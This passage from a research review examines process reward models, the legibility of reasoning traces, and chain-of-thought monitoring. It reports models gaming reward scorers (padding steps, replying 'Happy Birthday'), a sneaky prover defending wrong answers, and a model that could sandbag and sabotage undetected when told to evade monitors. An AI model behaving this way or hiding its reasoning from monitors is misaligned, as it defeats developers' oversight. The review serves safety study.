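Kim and Lee trained a solver for right answers and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier could check them, while a sneaky version of the translator argued for wrong answers. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game. This nearly eliminates the loss of accuracy from making solutions checkable, but the model trained in the ordinary game did far worse here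 than in OpenAI's experiment. Kim and Lee say that the lack of any reasoning before the written proof may have been another main cause of that model's low accuracy.

The translations were not tested on people. The paper describes them as generally shorter and more structured, and calls them faithful because they give the same answer as the solver 99.8% of the time. This is much weaker than causal faithfulness, because the translator can invent different working for an answer the solver has already fixed. If the answer is wrong, a reader may find a mistake in the translation that the solver never made.

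When the solver is wrong, the translator's reward favours explanations that are more convincing than average, though a reader would want one that exposes the mistake. The published formula gives −2 to an explanation with a below-average verifier score, and minus its standardised score to one with an above-average score. With four explanations per problem, a standardised score can't exceed 1.73, so above-average explanations of a wrong answer always earn more than below-average ones.

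### Readable traces and useful training material

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked whether the traces that people find clearest are also the best for training models. They used questions about which facts in a passage were true at the same time. Four models with between one and eight billion parameters learned to imitate one of four kinds of trace:

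- traces from DeepSeek-R1 that had reached the right answer
- summaries of those traces in under 100 words
- explanations written after the fact
- correct traces that a program had built from the relevant facts in the passage

Groups of 25 people each read five examples of one kind and rated them from 1 to 5. (The paper gives the total as 100 in some places and 125 in another.)

| Rating | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program-built traces |
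|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| The reasoning fits the given facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| The task was mentally demanding | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

Participants rated the R1 traces worst, but these traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. They rated the program-built traces clearest, though these were among the worst for training. The maze experiments showed a similar conflict between checkable traces and accuracy.

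This is good evidence that more readable traces aren't always more useful for training. It doesn't show that readability itself lowers accuracy, because the traces also differed in length and content. The participants rated how clear the traces seemed, and had no errors to find.

### Finding the wrong step

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is one of two studies that asked people to find errors. Its 125 participants each checked ten solutions to primary-school problems, judging whether each solution was correct and, if not, picking the wrong step. With plain text, they detected 73.5% of the errors and took 64.7 seconds per question. With the same reasoning drawn as an interactive diagram, they detected 85.6% and took 57.9 seconds. Results for two other interactive layouts were in between.

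These solutions had only four to seven steps and each flawed one contained a planted error, so missing about a quarter of the errors in plain text is a poor result. Also, 90% of the solutions were flawed. In ordinary use, people expect most solutions to be right and would probably check them less carefully. With so few sound solutions, the study also provides little evidence about how often people would reject one.

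Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, measured false alarms too. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and Wikipedia questions in several formats and planted one error in some of the solutions. Fifty participants then looked for errors. These are the results for the formats with written reasoning:

| Format | Located the planted error | False alarms on correct traces | Preferred overall |
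|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Text chosen by majority vote | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of subproblems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but check plain text better. However, the samples are small. Each participant judged each format once, so the false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% probably correspond to two cases in 26 and five in 24. The Wikipedia questions had planted errors in only two formats, the subproblems and the template, so the test wasn't quite the same for every format. Participants also judged their own abilities better than the paper suggests. They most often chose the subproblems as the best format for locating errors, and that format ranked second on this measure.

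The two studies seem to disagree about structure, possibly because Zhou and colleagues rearranged the same reasoning, while Lim and colleagues used different prompts that produced different text. A diagram can make a calculation easier to follow, whereas a plan adds text to check.

Lim and colleagues also asked which step led most directly to the answer. Agreement between participants ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Du and colleagues found that language models did badly at the similar task of identifying influential steps, so people may not be much better at telling from the text which steps mattered.

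### Trust after a missed error

A readable trace can also make people trust a wrong answer. In *HoT*, a 2025 study of highlighted reasoning, 63 students checked answers whose supporting facts were marked in colour in both the question and the trace. The highlights made them about 15 seconds faster but also more inclined to believe that an answer was right.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) examined trust in flawed reasoning. Participants with greater trust in the model and greater agreement with it detected fewer errors, and they were particularly bad at noticing missing steps. Trust seemed to depend mainly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict. This is partly unsurprising, since someone who misses an error has no reason to lose trust, but it means that a reader's confidence in a trace is poor evidence that the reader has checked it. The high ratings for the program-built traces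 in the study by Bhambri and colleagues are also poor evidence of checking.

In a small think-aloud study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants ended up agreeing with a wrong answer from ChatGPT in nine cases and disagreeing in four. They were slightly more confident when they agreed, and they said the explanations were one influence on how much they relied on the model. These 13 cases illustrate the problem but are too few to show how common it is.

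### Showing readers which steps are suspect

Flagging doubtful steps might help readers who would otherwise miss them. Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag, which splits a trace into sentences and works out which earlier sentences each one depends on. It checks factual claims by web search and uses a logic program to test whether conclusions follow. The display covers both parts of traceability by marking suspected errors in red, along with the later steps that depend on them.

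The system found 80% of the errors that human annotators had marked, but only 31% of its flags were right, so a reader would have to examine about three flags for every real error. GPT-5, given only a prompt to look for errors, found 66% of them, and 43% of its flags were right. Chen and colleagues prefer to catch more errors even if that means more false alarms, because checking a flag takes less work than searching a whole trace. That is reasonable if readers check the flags instead of simply believing them.

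One participant, a mathematics student, started from the final answer of a 97-step trace and followed the red links back. She found a subtraction where the model wrote that it would borrow from the thousands digit but never reduced that digit. Another participant saw DeepSeek-R1 recall some baseball statistics, mark them as uncertain, and then treat them as established facts a few steps later. Both participants could see how a mistake or a guess had carried through the trace.

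All 16 participants used the system and rated its help in locating errors at 6.25 out of 7. The study did not measure how often they found the right step or compare them with people reading plain text, so the paper's claim that the system works better than plain text is based on participants' opinions. Some participants found the diagrams unreadable when many steps were linked, and one said finding the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

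### From checkable solutions to rewarded steps

None of these studies trained a model with process rewards. Kirchner and colleagues and Kim and Lee rewarded whole solutions, and Bhambri and colleagues used imitation learning. The other studies tested people on solutions from existing models, and the flags in ReasonDiag didn't come from a process reward model.

The prover-verifier game shows that a reward based on the text can affect how well people check it, and that a weak model can partly substitute for a person during training. A process reward might have a similar effect if it penalised steps that are hard to check, as the labelling rules for PRM800K did. But a trace of easy steps isn't necessarily easy to check. A reader who needs five seconds per step can check only nine steps in 45 seconds, so a trace with 30 simple, correct steps could get a perfect score for every step and still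 be too long for that reader to check in time. A score for the whole solution can take its length into account.

The sneaky role may also matter more than whether the reward applies to a step or a solution. In another version of the experiment, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for a high verifier score, without assigning it roles, which is closer to ordinary training with a reward model. In a pilot with ten contractors, their accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. The verifier's size also mattered. When it was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to read. A PRM as capable as the model it trains might likewise reward steps that people can't follow.

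Researchers could run a direct test by training one copy of a model with an answer reward and another with both an answer reward and a process reward, then giving people a limited time to find the errors in both models' traces. They could also use a procedure from *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), in which participants who reject a solution give feedback at the step they think is wrong and the system continues from their assessment. This would show whether people who find an error can also get the model to correct it.

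## What happens when training rewards the text of the reasoning

Many of the training experiments described so far used learned scorers. These scorers make mistakes, so a model can learn to write steps that score well but don't help solve the problem. Rewarding the text can also change what a model writes without changing how it reaches its answer, which matters to anyone who reads traces to find out what the model is doing.

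### Adding up scores or taking the lowest

Suppose a solution has three steps and a PRM gives each of them 0.9, for a total of 2.7. If the model adds three empty steps, such as "Let us continue carefully," the PRM may well give each of those 0.9 too, because nothing in them is false. The total would then double to 5.4, though the solution is no better. FaithRL's models did something similar when they filled their traces with correct but uninformative sentences.

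Other ways of combining the scores give different results:

| Combined score | Three steps at 0.9 | The same steps and three empty ones | Three steps, one mistakenly scored 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| Lowest score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.16 |

Using the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution removes the incentive to pad, because an empty step can't raise it. But one mistakenly low score then determines the result. Adding up the step scores reduces the effect of a single low score, which is a problem when that score is accurate. A solution that includes one false step scored at 0.2 and three empty steps totals 4.7, while a sound solution without padding totals 2.7.

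Multiplying the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did to choose among finished solutions, penalises every extra step, useful or not. Using the lowest step score has a milder form of the same problem, since each extra step is another chance for the PRM to make a mistake. This is a drawback for traceability, because a reader usually wants a long calculation broken into small steps.

### How training against a PRM fails

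DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 listed PRMs among the project's unsuccessful attempts. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) cite that report and ask why PRMs that are good at picking solutions are so bad at training models. They mainly blame adding up step scores.

That practice also credits each step with the scores of all later steps. In one response from their training runs, the first three steps only planned how to rotate a complex number, and the next six tried to carry out the plan and made mistakes. The PRM gave the planning steps high scores and several of the later steps negative scores. Summing the scores gave the first step a credit of +2.54 and the first wrong step −1.07. Training therefore made planning more likely and attempts at a solution less likely, and the model learned to plan without solving anything.

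Their alternative gives every step up to the lowest-scoring one that lowest score, and gives later steps nothing. In practice they use a softer version, which multiplies each score by a weight:

weight of step i = exp(−score of i / T) / sum of exp(−score of j / T) over all steps j

A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. In the rotation example, with a T of 1, every step now received a small negative credit, and the largest penalty, −0.32, fell on the first wrong step. With the T of 0.1 used in training, adding three empty steps, each scored 0.95, would still raise the earlier solution's score from 0.90 to 0.92, so a slight incentive to pad remains.

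For the full experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K. It located first errors about as well as the Qwen team's PRM had in the original ProcessBench tests, with an F1 of 57.5 against 56.5. They then used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 problems from the MATH dataset. When they added up its scores for each step, training collapsed after 25 updates. By the 80th update, one model's average on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

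With the softened minimum, the averages were:

| Model | Before training | PRM rewards | Answer rewards | PRM rewards, plus answer rewards on a tenth of the problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |

PRM rewards alone did about as well as answer rewards with only around 30% as many updates. Combining the two worked best, but one model's average of 53.3 across five tests overstates the benefit. Most of its gain came from one small competition test, where the combination scored 82.5% and each reward alone scored 60%. On the other four tests, the combination averaged 46.0, compared with 45.4 and 45.3 for the single rewards. The other two models had smaller gains, but these were spread more evenly across the tests, so the combination probably does help.

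When training used PRM rewards alone, the softened minimum delayed failure but didn't prevent it. After about 270 updates, the PRM's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing. This PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening gets a high score. If the opening is the whole response, its score is also the response's lowest score. The table doesn't show this failure because Cheng and colleagues report the best saved version of each model.

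Another failure came from a method of comparing responses that subtracted the average step score of the other responses at every step. This penalised solutions for having more steps, so the model learned to write everything as a single step. Such a response might still be right, but its one step score covered the whole solution rather than any particular part of it.

Rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable at the normal settings. When the researchers doubled the process rewards, training collapsed again after 365 updates. Long, repetitive responses that still reached the right answer had begun to appear just four updates earlier. Withholding the reward from such responses hardly helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detection program did not detect.

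A better PRM would be harder to exploit in this way. But PRISM, which accepts fewer plausible wrong steps, also rejects more correct ones, and when the lowest step score sets the score for the whole solution, each rejection counts against all of it. The experiment measured success by final answers, so it's unclear whether the models whose training stayed stable wrote sounder steps.

### What the survey's ratings measure

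The survey of process reward models by Zheng and colleagues rates reward models on six qualities. It puts process reward models above outcome reward models for interpretability and below them for resistance to reward hacking.

The interpretability rating concerns the reward model's output. Step scores, or written reasons for them, don't make the traces of a model trained with those scores easier to understand. Even if a PRM's output is informative, a model trained against it for long enough could end up writing "Happy Birthday".

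On hacking, Zheng and colleagues give the standard deviations of length in tokens in PRM800K, 71.7 for steps and 50.6 for whole solutions. These aren't hacking rates, because they come from a fixed set of labelled solutions, and no model had trained against a scorer to produce them. Zheng and colleagues reason that more variation leaves more room for wordy, empty steps, which may be true. But the figures are odd, because a solution consists of several steps, so its total length should normally vary more than the length of one step. The second figure may be some kind of average.

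The survey also says that ORMs are hard to exploit because they rely on the true answer. That description fits an answer key better than an ORM, which can misjudge the answer. Cheng and colleagues compared their PRM with an answer key, not an ORM, so their experiment is evidence that PRMs are easier to exploit than answer keys, but it doesn't show that PRMs are easier to exploit than ORMs.

One method in the survey, PROF, uses a PRM more cautiously. It removes responses from the training data when the process and outcome scores conflict, such as when a correct answer has poorly rated reasoning. The model can't get a higher reward by adding steps. The PRM still influences which text the model learns from, so the method reduces the pressure on the trace but doesn't remove it.

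### Correct work and candid work

The failures in *Stop Summation* eventually showed up as wrong answers, so checking against an answer key could expose them. That check can't detect a trace becoming less informative while the answers stay good.

This worries developers because they use traces to monitor their models. A monitor is a second system, often another language model, that reads a model's reasoning and actions and flags signs of trouble. Monitorability is how reliably it can do this. In *CoT Monitoring*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used GPT-4o to look for reward hacking by a more advanced model working on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught far more reward hacking when it could read the traces than a monitor that saw only the actions and outputs. They also found that strong training pressure on reasoning text can make it less informative to a monitor.

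*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues against rewarding the text of reasoning traces. If training rewards only the outputs, the model is not trained to make its traces look good, so they may still contain useful information that it has learned to keep out of its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave.

This can conflict with a step-level reward. Suppose one trace for the pen problem reads "12 × 8 = 98. No, 96. Then 96 − 6 = 90," and another goes straight to 96 and then 90. A strict PRM might give the false product 0.1 and everything else 0.95. If a trace's reward is its lowest step score, the trace with the correction gets 0.1 and the tidy one gets 0.95. Training will then favour tidy traces, which the model can produce either by no longer making the mistake or by no longer writing it down. Both get the same reward because the PRM scores only the text.

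People who reward steps want correct work, so a tidy trace suits them. Others leave the trace unrewarded because they want it to be candid, and they find the slip useful because it shows that the model was unsure of a simple multiplication. Traceability requires some correctness and some candor. Fewer false lines help a reader repair an argument, but finding out why the model went wrong requires seeing the false lines that led it there.

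How much the aims conflict probably depends on what the scorer penalises. A model rewarded for correct cell counts, as HERMES was, has no obvious reason to conceal its doubts about the question, whereas one marked down for anything suspicious or untidy has a reason to leave it out. PRMs for mathematics fall somewhere in between. The evidence on monitoring comes from other kinds of grader, so it applies to these PRMs only indirectly.

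### What developers do

OpenAI has a policy against directly grading traces while it trains reasoning models, but it has broken the policy by accident. It disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that a new automated check had found graded traces in training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure on traces would make them less useful for monitoring, and it kept the policy.

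Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed a draft of that disclosure. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes two main lines of evidence. Giving graders access to the traces had no easily measured effect on their scores, and OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on traces. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any released model did, and the properties that OpenAI measured did not change substantially.

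The reviewer largely agrees with OpenAI but thinks these tests could miss a rare effect. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes. Suppose the model mentioned a troubling goal in 0.1% of those episodes and lost reward each time. That would be 15 episodes in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently in error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while both of OpenAI's measures stayed the same. The reviewer puts the chance of something like this at perhaps 3% and says the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the accident caused.

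Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the company reported that a technical error had exposed reasoning traces to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on monitorability, so preventing such errors wasn't a top priority for the company.

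Redwood suggests reading 100 random examples of what the reward function receives. This would almost certainly catch an error in 8% of episodes, but would have at most a 1% chance of catching one in 0.01% of episodes. A more sensitive check is to edit the trace, leave the rest of the response alone, and see whether the reward changes. This applies the edit test for causal faithfulness to the grader instead of the model.

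In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of such pressure, but OpenAI's own disclosure came later. A company's policy is therefore weak evidence of what happened in a particular training run, even when the company means to follow it and informed outsiders believe it has.

### Astra's less informative traces

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's technical documentation calls the fall in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra had more control over its reasoning trace and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without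 detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

This was a change from earlier in the year. GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first model for which OpenAI published a measure of how well a model can steer its own trace. An accompanying study found that reasoning models almost always failed at this, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

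OpenAI doesn't name a cause in training in its overview, so we can't conclude that rewards on the text are to blame. Astra also reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes the text through the same layers several times before writing the next token. Looping allows more computation between written words, so it increases the opaque serial depth that Brown-Cohen and colleagues measured. Several experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) feared that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, but they weren't claiming that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor.

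If OpenAI kept to its policy with Astra, monitorability fell even though training never directly rewarded the trace. Leaving traces unrewarded would remove one source of pressure on them, but it wouldn't guarantee that they stay faithful to the model's reasoning. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit models that don't depend on the trace.

By November 2026 OpenAI was evaluating monitorability during training as well as before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had also agreed to let four outside organisations examine its work. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers and whether the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. Apollo plans to publish its findings, though OpenAI can ask it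 to remove confidential information. An outside team with access to training records could check claims about training that a policy statement can't establish on its own.

### Rewarding the solution and leaving the reasoning alone

A developer who wants both correct solutions and candid reasoning could have the model write them separately. The model first reasons in a private trace that no grader sees, then writes a solution for the reader. A PRM scores only the steps of the solution. For the pen problem, the private trace could contain "98. No, 96", while the solution gives the two correct lines. The reader checks the solution, and the monitor reads the private trace.

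DeepSeek came close to rewarding the text of the reasoning with DeepSeekMath-V2, whose verifier grades finished proofs. The R1 report had listed process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeekMath-V2 returned to using a learned model to judge reasoning, but without scoring each step. The model is also rewarded for assessing its own proof honestly, which encourages candour about the written proof but not about how the model arrived at it.

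Kim and Lee use a separate solver and translator, so the reward for legible explanations can't affect the solver. A single model uses the same parameters to produce the private trace and the solution, so training on one can affect the other. Redwood Research notes that researchers have observed this spillover from rewarded outputs to unrewarded traces, and thinks it may well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. One of its researchers also guesses that Claude models put less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's models do, largely because Claude models don't clearly separate thinking from output.

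Grading one model's reasoning can also affect later models. Developers sometimes train new models on text from older ones, so a new model could learn to write uninformative traces even if nobody ever graded its own.

Developers can also avoid the conflict by using the PRM only to choose among finished solutions, so that its scores don't affect how the model writes them. This takes more computation, because the model must write many solutions to each problem. The protection is lost if a developer later trains a model to imitate the chosen solutions, because that model learns from text the PRM preferred.

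If a model writes its solution separately from its reasoning, the traceability claim holds only in part. As with Kim and Lee's translations, an error in the written solution may not be the one that misled the model. Finding and fixing a false line is often enough for a proof, because readers can judge a proof without knowing how its author found it. It's less useful when an agent has deleted the wrong files, because a report written afterwards might describe the deletion correctly without showing why the agent did it.
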